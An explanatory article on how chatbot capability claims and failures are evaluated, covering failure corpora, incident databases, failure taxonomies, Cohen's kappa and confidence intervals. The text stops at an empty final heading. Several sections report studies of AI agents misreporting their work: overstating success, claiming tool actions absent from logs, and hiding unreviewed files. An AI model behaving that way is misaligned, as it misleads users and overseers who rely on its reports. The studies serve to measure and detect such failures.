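# Claimed and actual chatbot capabilities: how failures are evaluated and reported

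## What does it mean to claim that a chatbot can do something?

A chatbot is a computer program that people can converse with in ordinary language. Well-known examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The companies that make and sell chatbots say that the programs can summarise contracts, write software or explain a diagnosis, and critics, researchers, journalists and regulators check whether they can. A capability claim is a statement, explicit or implied, that a chatbot can do a task or does it at a stated rate. Many arguments over such claims are never resolved because the two sides have different claims in mind. For example, one person may correctly point out that a chatbot did a very hard task, while another correctly points out that it got an easy one wrong.

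### The model and the product around it

A chatbot is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that its developers have trained on huge amounts of text. The model takes in some text and computes a probability for every word fragment that might come next. The software picks one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. This choice usually involves chance, so the same question can produce different answers.

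Reducing the role of chance does not fully eliminate variation between runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each of their test tasks five times with the "temperature", the setting that controls randomness, at zero wherever the model allowed it. Results still varied. The causes they list are that servers process many customers' requests together, that the size of the batch changes with the load, and that computers round sums slightly differently depending on the order of the additions. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally probable fragments of text the model picks, and the answers diverge from there.

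A chatbot is usually more than a model. The company adds hidden instructions (the "system prompt") about tone, length and forbidden subjects, and often a search tool that fetches web pages and adds their text to the model's input. An answer may therefore be wrong because the model erred, because the search returned an outdated page, or because the instructions cut the answer short. The company can also change any of these parts at any time, without notice and under the same product name, so a test result applies only to the product as it was on the date of the test.

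Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, put the difficulty into an equation. They write the score that a tester observes on question $i$ as

$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the underlying capability that the tester wants to know, $s(x_i)$ is a shift due to the way the question is phrased, $r(h)$ is a shift due to settings such as temperature, $g(c)$ is a shift due to context such as the system prompt, and $\epsilon_i$ is random noise. Repeating the test averages out the noise but does not remove the shifts. If a badly written system prompt lowers a chatbot's score by ten points, a thousand repetitions with that prompt will still give scores about ten points too low. A score is therefore an inference about capability that depends on what the tester assumed about the other terms in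 the equation.

### What counts as a failure

A failure is an answer or action that falls short of a standard stated before grading. A grader who sets the standard after reading the answers can make almost any chatbot look good or bad. An error rate is the number of failures divided by the number of answers graded, for a stated set of questions, product and date. If a tester grades 40 answers and finds eight failures, the error rate is 20%. Eight screenshots of failures on social media don't give an error rate, because nobody knows the denominator, which is the total number of answers they came from.

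Hallucination is a narrower term than failure. It means content that a chatbot presents as fact although it is false or unsupported by its sources, such as an invented court ruling. A correct date also counts if the chatbot attributes it to a web page that does not contain it. Refusing to answer a reasonable question or leaving out a deadline can be a failure without being a hallucination, so a chatbot that rarely hallucinates can still fail often.

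### Four kinds of claim, and what would test them

The most modest claim is that a chatbot can do a task at all. One real success is enough to establish it, provided that the chatbot produced it. A right answer to a yes-or-no question is weak evidence, since guessing would be right half the time, but a long proof that passes every check is strong evidence. Failures count for much less against a claim of ability. In August 2026 *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, in Scientific American, reported that Claude had not managed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic acknowledged this when it announced a related result. Three months later a mathematician and Claude had a proof. To refute a claim of ability, a critic would need many failures under conditions that gave the chatbot every chance to succeed, and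 even then the refutation would apply only to the version tested.

A single success or failure can't confirm or refute a claim about a rate, such as "95% accurate", because a chatbot that is right 95% of the time still gives about five wrong answers in every hundred. The seller supports the claim by grading a suitable sample of answers and reporting how many were graded. A critic refutes it by grading a fresh sample of the same kind and finding a rate that differs from the advertised one by more than chance would plausibly explain. The exception is a claim that allows no errors, such as "never invents a citation", which a single invented citation disproves.

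A claim that a chatbot beats people or a rival chatbot needs scores for both sides, on the same questions and by the same standard. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions for such comparisons, using self-driving cars as its case. US regulators collect crash reports, but the raw counts cannot rank the operators, because a firm whose cars drive more miles, or harder ones, has more chances to crash. A better study that the paper describes compared 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo rides with benchmarks for human drivers, but even that result applies only to the kinds of roads and conditions it covered. Similarly, the chatbot with the most users can produce the most screenshots of blunders even if it is no worse than its rivals.

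People often don't say clearly what they are comparing a chatbot with. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. One interviewee said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students did that well with a search engine, which may be true, but the students are hypothetical. NPR's own comparison with search engines covered only one outcome, the failure to challenge a false narrative in any way.

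The last kind of claim is implicit. A public office that puts a box marked "Ask about your benefits" on its website implies that the answers are good enough to act on. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that institutions should have to provide evidence for each consequential claim, including those implied by an interface. Implied claims can be badly wrong. For example, Rabanser and colleagues list an incident in which a New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. They also cite a 2024 report that a tribunal in British Columbia had confirmed that companies are liable for what their chatbots tell people.

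General test scores for the underlying model provide little support for an implied promise. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* points out that a provider's evidence of general capability doesn't establish whether the local set-up preserves the test conditions. Grading answers to the questions people ask on that particular website would provide better evidence. The paper also rejects any universal threshold for how good the answers must be, because this depends on how serious the errors are, whom they affect, whether anyone can undo them and what the alternatives are. Small print warning that the chatbot "can make mistakes" weakens the promise but gives users no idea how often to expect them.

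### "This assistant answers tax questions accurately"

Suppose a software company advertises that its tax assistant answers questions "accurately." The claim seems to be about how often the assistant is right, but it gives no rate, and "accurately" could mean several things. *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024) describes four levels that a tester should work through: the loose background concept (here, accuracy), a precise definition of it, an instrument such as a question set with a grading rule, and the measurements themselves. It argues that people who evaluate AI tend to go straight from the loose concept to the instrument. For the tax assistant, skipping the definition leaves at least four decisions unstated.

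A tax assistant's accuracy depends partly on which questions it is asked, so the same assistant can have two different scores that are both correct. Looking up the size of a standard allowance is easy, while working out what a self-employed person owes after moving between two states mid-year is not. If the assistant gets 98% of the look-up questions and 60% of the harder ones right, it scores 94.2% on a test with nine look-ups for every hard question. Customers who ask equal numbers of each get right answers 79% of the time.

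Whether a chatbot can do something also depends on who is asking. An accountant with a tax question will mention the facts that decide the answer, but a first-time filer may not know which facts those are. Language may matter too, and ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) tested whether chatbots' answers to election questions got worse in Spanish. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports on research into how answers differ between users, though the researchers thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

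A claim about what a chatbot can do also needs to specify the version. ISD named the models behind the six consumer chatbots it tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so readers can tell whether the findings apply to the product they are using. For claims about tax, the date matters because both the law and the software change.

The remaining choice is how wrong an answer must be to count as wrong, and it can affect the result more than the others. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) describes a study in which the firm Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. When the standard also covered bias and the choice of sources, 90% failed. States United, a US group that works on elections, likewise found answers that were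 technically accurate but left out things a voter needed, such as a pointer to official sources. A tax assistant that gives the right deduction but omits the filing deadline raises the same problem, because its maker and its critics could agree on what it said and still disagree about whether the answer was accurate.

With those decisions made, the advertisement might read: "In April 2026 we randomly selected 500 questions that our self-employed customers had typed and put them to the current version with search switched on. Two tax preparers judged 93% of the answers correct and complete." An outsider could repeat this test to check the claim.

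### Ability, reliability and results in use

"Can" means different things in the four kinds of claim. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, the possession of a capability, from performance, its successful display. For chatbots, it helps to divide performance further into ability, reliability and results in use. Ability is what a system can do under good conditions, with a skilled user, the right tools and many attempts. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds when repeating the same or a similar task. Results in use are what ordinary people achieve, given their own half-explained questions and what they do with the answers.

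An average score can hide the gap between ability and reliability. Two assistants might each succeed on half of all attempts at a hundred tasks. If one always succeeds at the same fifty and fails at the rest, its owner soon learns what to give it. If the other has an even chance on every attempt at every task, its owner can't predict when it will succeed. Rabanser and colleagues looked for this kind of difference in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and over two years of releases reliability improved much less than accuracy. Some measures did improve noticeably, including how well the agents' stated confidence matched their success, and the researchers acknowledge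 that two sets of tasks are a narrow base. Reliability still matters in practice, because an agent that succeeds nine times in ten may be useful to someone who checks its work but will usually fail at least once in a long day of unattended work.

In 2026, the gap between chatbots' abilities and their everyday results has been about as wide as it has ever been. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow (Computational Complexity, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). He wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, after running the 17 million lines of code through several independent checking programs,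 the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the code proves the right statement (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Yet in October, 13.9% of chatbots' answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, according to a study reported by NPR (McQue, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026).

These facts do not conflict, because they come from very different conditions. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays a description of Alpöge's work with Claude as months of repeated, expert-guided effort. He could discard failed attempts, and only one had to succeed, which a computer could check. By contrast, most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. But the number of successes does not give an error rate unless we also know how many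 problems were tried.

The answer to a voter's question depends on local facts that go out of date, even if the question looks trivial beside the Riemann hypothesis. States United's *AI and Elections* explains that registration deadlines, postal-ballot procedures and polling places differ between states, counties and even precincts, and change with every election. The voter asks once and gets one answer, which no program will check. A voter who checks it against the county's own rules has done the job the chatbot was supposed to do.

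## How are chatbot failures recorded and sorted?

When a chatbot gives a voter the wrong registration deadline, usually nobody records the error. The voter may never notice it, and one who does will probably just look elsewhere. The public hears only about the small share of failures that someone noticed, saved and reported. Several groups collect these reports, each with its own rules for what to accept and how to label it, and those rules limit what anyone can learn from the collections.

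### The collections that followed ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within days people were posting its mistakes on social media. Gary Marcus, a scientist and author, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, had spent years devising tests to expose the limits of language models. They thought many of the public's tests were more creative than their own. But the results were scattered across the internet, and outside scientists could not see whatever records OpenAI kept. In January 2023, Marcus, Davis and a few colleagues opened a corpus, or collection of examples, that anyone could read or add to.

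Marcus and Davis gave three reasons for this in *Large Language Models like ChatGPT say The Darnedest Things*. First, answers vary by chance, so a single screenshot is weak evidence of what the chatbot usually does. Second, outsiders could not see the text on which OpenAI had trained the model. Earlier research had found that language models do arithmetic more accurately with numbers that are common in their training text, such as 24, than with rarer ones, such as 23. A right answer may therefore depend partly on a similar example in that text, which nobody outside the company can check. Third, people can ask a very wide range of things. Marcus and Davis had been thinking about tests for language models for three years, including tests of simple arithmetic, but they had never thought to check whether the models could count.

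A contributor had to name the model, briefly describe the error, supply a screenshot or the text, and give an email address for verification. The type of error, a link and further comments were optional. The form had no field for how many times the contributor had tried the question, or for how many other questions the chatbot had answered correctly.

Marcus and Davis called their list of error types "rough, arbitrary, and incomplete". It included a catch-all "other", and contributors could and did add their own labels. The labels included "Math", "Physical Reasoning", "Feeble humor" and "Misunderstanding 'same'", and many entries had more than one. The corpus gained about a hundred entries in its first five days. The organisers preferred to include too much rather than too little, so they accepted some examples that they did not find fully convincing.

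They left out successes because another site, ShareGPT, already collected ChatGPT's answers of all kinds. They also wanted to balance press coverage that they thought focused too much on what the chatbot did well. Critics could fairly call the corpus one-sided, but adding successes would not have produced an error rate, because the mix would still have depended on what people chose to submit.

The corpus's later history is hard to trace. Sean McGregor, who leads the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of AI harms, asked in a comment on the announcement whether his team could copy some of the entries. In *AI in Business & Entrepreneurship*, Fox credits the project with inspiring his own collection of errors in business uses of AI. But the corpus does not appear in *Reports on Informal Experiments*, the web page where Davis lists his tests up to July 2025. The page does include a test from that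 month, in which he gave 20 handcrafted maths problems to three variants of ChatGPT. The test is much smaller than a corpus open to anyone online, but readers know how many problems it contained.

In February 2023, Ali Borji, a researcher at the company Quintic AI, published *A Categorical Archive of ChatGPT Failures* (Borji, 2023). It sorts examples, mainly from Twitter, into eleven categories: reasoning, logic, maths and arithmetic, factual errors, bias and discrimination, wit and humour, coding, grammar and spelling, self-awareness, ethics and morality, and "other failures", such as long-windedness.

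Some entries are plain mistakes. ChatGPT said that 103 is not prime because 3 and 101 divide it. Whether other entries are mistakes depends on what the reader considers the right answer. Asked how many of five birds remain on a branch after someone shoots one off it, ChatGPT answered four. Borji counts this as a failure and gives the correct answer as none, presumably because the other birds would fly away, but a maths teacher might well accept four. With no standard stated in advance, the archive mixes failures with answers that the collector didn't like.

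Borji acknowledges that he chose the headings arbitrarily and that one failure can belong under several. For example, ChatGPT wrote that Jupiter is less dense than Saturn, then gave densities of 1.33 grams per cubic centimetre for Jupiter and 0.69 for Saturn. Borji files this under logic, but it is also a factual error, and someone else might call it a failure to compare two numbers. Any count of failures per heading would depend on such choices.

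He hoped that the archive would be a reference point for measuring progress, and some failures had disappeared by the time he published. But an archive of failures tends to show progress even when there is none. Suppose a chatbot gets a certain question wrong 30% of the time, and the question enters the archive after one of those wrong answers. When somebody tries it again, the unchanged chatbot will get it right 70% of the time. A fair comparison would ask the old and new versions the question equally often, if the old version is still available.

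### Rules of entry in incident databases

An incident database has a narrower purpose because it records harm rather than every error. The AI Incident Database, which draws mainly on news reports, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. ChatGPT's mistake about 103 would not qualify. A pharmacy chatbot that recommended ten times the right dose probably would, even if a pharmacist caught the error in time. The definition says "alleged" because the editors record what their sources claim and do not rule on every claim. They group news articles about the same event under one incident number, so the database has more articles than incidents.

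Chatbots fit this system awkwardly because one product can cause much the same harm thousands of times. Lam (2022) describes two changes proposed for the database after its first two years. Cases that involved a risk of harm but no harmful event had built up in a backlog, and would now go on a separate list of "issues". Repeated cases from the same system would become "variants" of an incident. McGregor wanted to collect the ChatGPT errors as variants so that his team could add many similar cases without fully editing each one.

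Other databases define incidents differently. The monitor described in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights or legal duties, and harm to property, communities or the environment. It also records events that could plausibly lead to such harm, under the label "hazards". A third database, AIAAIC, counts an event as an incident only if it "becomes public", according to the definition quoted in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), so it excludes harms that nobody publicises.

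The OECD's monitor includes an entry titled *California Colleges' AI Chatbots Provide Inaccurate Information, Frustrating Students*. Community colleges had spent millions of dollars on chatbots to answer questions about admissions and campus services, but the chatbots often gave outdated or wrong information. Software wrote the entry's summary and its explanation of why the case counts as an incident. According to the explanation, nobody had reported an injury or a breach of the law, but the chatbots made it harder for students to deal with admissions and financial aid. An editor who read the definition of an incident strictly might have rejected the case. The entry lists the industry, the people affected and the type of harm, but not how many questions the chatbots answered or how many they got wrong.

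Human reviewers disagree about such cases too. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) points to three recorded incidents that may not qualify, depending on the definition, and recommends regular audits of the databases. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty is unavoidable. News reports often leave it unclear what caused a harm, how far it spread or how the system worked, and an editor can't recover those details by reading more carefully.

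### The missing denominator

One authentic entry is enough to establish that a kind of failure happens, which is especially useful to people who test chatbots. A developer who had never thought to check whether a chatbot can count could read the corpus, write 200 counting questions and measure how often the chatbot fails. The corpus alone can't be used to calculate that rate because it doesn't record the total number of attempts.

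Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions and gets 2% of them wrong. That leaves 20,000 failures for people to post. A better chatbot that gets only 0.5% wrong but answers ten million questions produces 50,000. What the public sees depends on one more quantity, the share of failures that people bother to share:

$$\text{posts} = \text{answers} \times \text{error rate} \times \text{share of failures posted}$$

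Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions and gets 2% of them wrong. If people post one failure in a hundred, there will be 200 posts. A chatbot that gets 20% of a million questions wrong will also have 200 posts if people post only one failure in a thousand. Someone who sees only the posts can't tell which chatbot is wrong more often.

Incident databases have the same problem. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), a raw count mixes how much people use a system, how often that use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to report it. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that only a very small fraction of the incidents in the media reach the AI Incident Database, and nearly all of those come from reports in English. The number of articles attached to an incident is also a poor guide to public interest, because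 a single prolific contributor often submits many of them.

Incident counts are least reliable for comparing companies. In the data behind *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, OpenAI has more incidents than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, which owns Google. That figure is not adjusted for how many people use ChatGPT, and the paper warns that the databases over-represent large, English-speaking companies. The entries are also not independent, because one product can generate many incidents and databases may record related events separately, as *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) points out in its study of 1,331 incidents involving children. Its sources also favour sudden and alarming events over harm that builds up slowly.

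Reporting habits change over time, so even counting the same database year after year doesn't reliably get around this. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), public interest in AI brings in more reports, while growing familiarity makes each new incident less newsworthy. The paper suggests that under-reporting probably far outweighs the extra attention, but this is a judgment rather than a measurement.

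Incident counts are also hard to interpret because one entry may describe harm to a single person and another harm to many. Mengesha and colleagues looked at how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, self-harm among US users seeking support. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and twelve for 2025. Each 2024 entry concerned one person, as did some of the 2025 entries, but three of the latter described safety tests and three summarised harm to many people. The researchers' software estimated that the twelve entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. The number of entries had therefore risen sixfold in a year, and the estimated number of cases at least five-thousandfold. Neither increase shows whether a conversation with a chatbot had become more dangerous.

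Their remedy is to estimate harm and use separately and then compare the trends. If harmful conversations double while total conversations triple, the share of conversations that are harmful falls by a third, even though a newspaper could truthfully report that cases had doubled. Where the evidence is too weak for even a rough estimate, they leave the question unclassified. Aviation has long had the figures for this kind of comparison. According to the AI Incident Database, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

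The companies that run chatbots hold most of the missing numbers. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends that researchers work with those companies to obtain audit data and logs of near misses, which are failures caught before they took effect. If researchers can get access to real conversations, they can also get a denominator for a failure rate by grading every conversation in a random sample.

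### How researchers build a taxonomy

A taxonomy is a list of kinds of failure with rules for assigning each case to a kind. Borji's archive has the list but not the rules. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, November 2026) is a careful example of how such rules work. It studies the reports that coding agents write when they finish a piece of work. In one case, a user asked an agent to fix a database with missing tables. The agent changed the code and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new routine discarded every instruction it was supposed to run.

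The researchers started with 1,221 examples of inaccurate reporting that an earlier team had marked in SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and agents. They kept those in which the user had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted the problem, which left 395 claims. They compared each claim with the log of what the agent had done and wrote down what was wrong. They then grouped the recurring problems into eleven kinds of false or unsupported claim, which they named and defined, with examples, in a codebook. The eleven kinds fall into four broader groups: misreported observations, misattributed evidence, overstated success and faulty technical explanations.

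Next, two of the authors sorted the claims independently. If the definitions are clear, two people should usually give the same claim the same label. The authors assigned 339 claims to a category and left the other 56 unresolved because they could not tell from the logs what had happened. This is better than forcing every claim into a category.

Measuring how well two people agree takes some care, since even careless graders will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that allows for this. Suppose two graders each mark the same 100 answers as "error" or "fine", with these results:

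| | Grader B: error | Grader B: fine |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader A: error** | 20 | 10 |
| **Grader A: fine** | 10 | 60 |

They agree on 80 answers, so the observed agreement, $p_o$, is 0.80. Each grader said "error" 30 times and "fine" 70 times. If they had handed out those labels at random, both would have said "error" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the answers and "fine" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. The agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is therefore 0.58. Kappa is the graders' improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible:

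$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.58}{1 - 0.58} \approx 0.52$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The graders in the example agree 80% of the time, but their kappa is only about 0.5. For the eleven kinds of false claim, Yang and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.757, ranging from 0.655 to 0.934, so some kinds were easier to recognise than others.

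Two graders can agree often and still have a low kappa when nearly all the answers get the same label. *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (Maiorano, 2026) reports an exercise in which two people judged 60 answers from a company's chatbot. They agreed 83.3% of the time, slightly more than the graders in the example above, but their kappa was only 0.359 because most of their agreement was on answers that nearly anyone would have passed. Those figures imply that they would have agreed about 74% of the time by chance, as would happen if each of them passed roughly 85% of the answers.

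Kappa measures only whether two people apply a rule in the same way, and they can apply a bad rule very consistently. Maiorano's own taxonomy has ten kinds of failure. He started with five known problems and added others as they turned up in tests, stopping when about 200 failed conversations had been reviewed by hand and the last eight test runs had produced no new kinds. One of the ten is "persona break", meaning that the simulated customer in the test acted out of character. Persona breaks are faults in the test, not the chatbot, but they make up 21 of the 224 failures in his results. The total would therefore be misleading even if two graders agreed on all 21.

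In the study of coding agents, 69.3% of the classified claims overstated the agent's success. This is a share of the false claims that users had caught and agents had admitted, not a share of all reports. It probably exaggerates how common overstatements of success are among all false claims, since users soon notice that a program still crashes but may never notice that an agent has misdescribed a log. To find out how often reports are false, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 conversations, which yielded 435 work reports. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of these reports, or 37%. One author labelled the reports and another checked the labels, which is a weaker safeguard than having two people label them independently.

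### Sorting by subject, cause or severity

One early entry in the January 2023 corpus describes a simple arithmetic error that led ChatGPT to give dangerously bad medical advice. It is labeled "Math" and "Misinformation / Factual Error". These labels, like most of Borji's headings, describe the subject of the failure, which anyone can usually tell from a screenshot. They help testers decide which areas to examine, but they group this dangerous advice with a miscounted list of words.

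Sorting by cause is more useful to the people who fix the product. Maiorano's categories include losing track of the conversation, giving a stock reply and sending the question to the wrong part of the system, and each points to a different piece of software. His team traced many of the stock replies to a fallback phrase that a programmer had written into the code. Fixing it cut such replies from 40% to 8%. Nobody outside the company could have known from the answers that the language model hadn't caused the problem, and outsiders who sort by cause are often guessing.

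Many failures also have more than one cause. A chatbot might misread a question, retrieve an old web page and then state the result without any warning. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* assigns one primary failure to each incident, which keeps the totals simple but leaves out the other causes.

Severity matters most to the person who acts on the answer, and it is the hardest of the three to judge from the text alone. The same wrong dose is harmless to a novelist but dangerous to a patient. Evaluators can address this by deciding in advance, for each case, which shortcomings matter most. *CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang et al., November 2026) tested shopping advice from ten models on 169 requests. Experts wrote 1,328 criteria and sorted them into three tiers, with "Core" for what a reply must do, "Excellence" for especially helpful advice, and "Safety" for risks specific to the request. GPT-6.1-Sol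 met 95.9% of the Core criteria and 29.6% of the Excellence criteria, while Claude Opus 5 met 89.0% and 39.8%. Which of the two failed more therefore depends on the tier, which a single count of failures would not show.

Another way is to measure a failure's consequences. Yang and colleagues found that after users challenged a false report, sorting out the problem took 4.3 more messages from the user on average and nearly 13 minutes of the agent's recorded working time. These figures leave out the time users spent reading and thinking, and any damage from false reports that they believed.

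### The test decides which failures appear

A taxonomy can sort only the failures that have been recorded, and different tests reveal different failures. Maiorano tested his company's chatbot, which runs on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, in three ways between February and May 2026. First, he asked it single questions from a question bank, and it passed 97% of the time on average. Second, he had a language model carry on 15 conversations with natural follow-up questions. In four of them, the chatbot completely lost track of the conversation, although its first answer had been good enough to pass. Third, he had a language model play customers trying to complete a task. Across 108 such scenarios, 70% of the conversations passed in the best run.

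The kinds of failure also differed. Failures on single questions were mainly invented information and leaked computer code. Among the 224 failures with simulated customers, only two involved invented information and none involved leaked code. In more than half, the chatbot pursued the wrong goal or gave a stock reply. In one scenario, a customer asked which option had the highest score and then told the chatbot to apply it to a project. The chatbot named the right option, then said the customer could change it in the settings. Someone grading the two replies separately might accept both, even though the chatbot didn't do what the customer asked.

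These results come from one product, tested by its own developer, and the model that graded the simulated conversations had not been checked against human graders. The rates may not hold elsewhere. But single questions probably can't reveal that a chatbot forgets what a customer said two messages ago.

Some failures do not show in the conversation. An agent acts by making tool calls, which are commands to open a file, run a program or save a record, and software can log every one. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, June 2026) compared what agents said with these logs. On 8 of 50 turns, a coding agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 claimed to have done something, such as making a note, when the log contained no matching call. A financial adviser built on the same model had instructions to record every substantive discussion of a client's finances, but recorded only 10 of 40. Bousetouane picked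 these cases as illustrations from 470 test runs designed to put the agents under pressure, so they show that such failures happen but not how common they are.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, September 2026) tested twelve models on five jobs that each involved reviewing a set of files, such as checking mathematical proofs or looking for security flaws. The files were short enough for every model to take in. The researchers checked the logs to see which files each agent had opened, and counted a file if a single distinctive line from it had reached the agent. Even with this lenient count, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent misled the user, either by claiming to have reviewed everything or by not mentioning the gap.

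Which model looks best depends on what counts as a failure. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed to have done a complete review in 8 of its 100 runs, the lowest rate of the twelve models, but in another 54 runs it left files out without saying so. Claude Opus 5 made false claims in 36 runs but always mentioned the gap in its other incomplete reviews. If unmentioned gaps also count as failures, Claude Opus 5 has the lowest rate, with 36 misleading runs against 62 for Grok-4.6. For someone relying on a security review, an unmentioned gap is probably about as bad as a false claim.

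Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also did worse work. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and these agents missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. A user can't see this from the final report, and checking the log of a long job by hand would take much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Software can do some of the checking, and a good taxonomy helps. Yang and colleagues gave 419 work reports and their logs to GPT-6 Astra and asked whether it could find any false claims. They also used the same model to build a detector that looks for the kinds of false claim in their taxonomy and compares each claim with the log. On a scale where 100% means missing no false claims and flagging no true ones, the detector scored 93%, about 13 percentage points more than the simple request.

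## How is an error rate measured, and how certain is it?

Suppose the company that sells the tax assistant publishes the more careful version of its advertisement, which says that 93% of 500 answers were correct and complete. A consumer group checks this by asking the assistant 500 questions, and counts 70 wrong answers. That is an error rate of 14%, twice the 7% implied by the company's figure. Whether this shows that the company's claim is wrong depends on how the group chose the questions and ran the test, and on how good its graders were.

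Testers have no settled routine for measuring error rates and their uncertainty. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance that the US standards agency NIST released for comment in early 2026, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". However, most of what testers need is ordinary statistics.

### Choosing the questions and running the test

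The group first has to decide which questions its error rate should cover. The company's claim is about questions typed by self-employed customers, so the group needs similar ones. It probably can't see the company's logs, but it could ask a few hundred self-employed people for the tax questions they have recently typed into a chatbot. It then draws 500 of these at random, so that nobody's view of which questions are interesting affects the result. Questions that the group's staff wrote to trip up the assistant might expose more weaknesses, but the resulting error rate would apply only to trick questions. The group can deliberately include a larger share of hard questions if it gives each one less weight when calculating the overall error rate.

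Next, the group defines the product it is testing by recording the date, the version and whether search is on. It starts a new conversation for each question so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. It should also leave the settings as customers have them. Some testers turn the temperature down to zero to get steadier answers, but *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against this because it can change the score. For example, suppose a model's chance of answering correctly on a true-or-false test is spread evenly between one-third and 100% across the questions. At the normal temperature, the model scores 67% on average. At zero, it always gives its more probable answer, which is correct for three-quarters of the questions, so it scores 75%.

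Asking each question more than once shows whether the assistant always gets it wrong or only sometimes. Occasional errors are harder for customers to notice, because most who ask the question get good advice.

The group writes its grading rules before anyone reads the answers. A wrong figure counts as an error, and so does a missing deadline if the customer would need it. Graders can revise the rules after trying them on spare answers, if those answers don't count toward the result. If the test includes rival products, the group removes the product names and shuffles the answers, because a grader who knows which company produced an answer may grade it more or less leniently. Two people then grade every answer without seeing each other's marks, and a third settles the disagreements. The group should publish how often the first two agreed, along with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement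 by chance.

### What 70 errors in 500 answers can show

Another random sample of 500 questions would probably not have produced exactly 70 errors. The standard error estimates how much the rate would vary from sample to sample:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.14 \times 0.86}{500}} \approx 0.0155$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Here that distance is 3 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 11% to 17%. If the group repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true rate. The group would need four times as many questions to halve the interval's width.

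The company's 7% lies well outside that interval. It also comes from a sample, and its own interval of about 5% to 9% doesn't overlap with the first. Chance in the choice of questions is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, though a difference in the kind of question or the strictness of the grading could.

A test that finds no errors also leaves some uncertainty. An assistant with a true error rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of answering 300 independent questions without a mistake. So after 300 correct answers, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 10,000 errors a year for a product that answers a million questions a year. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the true error rate after a test with no errors is three divided by the number of questions.

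Comparing two products takes less data if both answer the same questions. Suppose a rival assistant gets 55 of the 500 wrong, or 11%. Treated as separate samples, the two rates differ by 3 points, give or take 4, so the group can't say which product is better. But suppose both assistants failed on 45 of the questions, the first alone failed on 25, and the rival alone failed on 10. The 45 shared failures don't help show which is better. Accounting for this overlap narrows the interval for the difference to between about 0.7 and 5.3 points, which favours the rival. Miller recommends this paired method wherever possible, since the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

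### Ten answers to the same question

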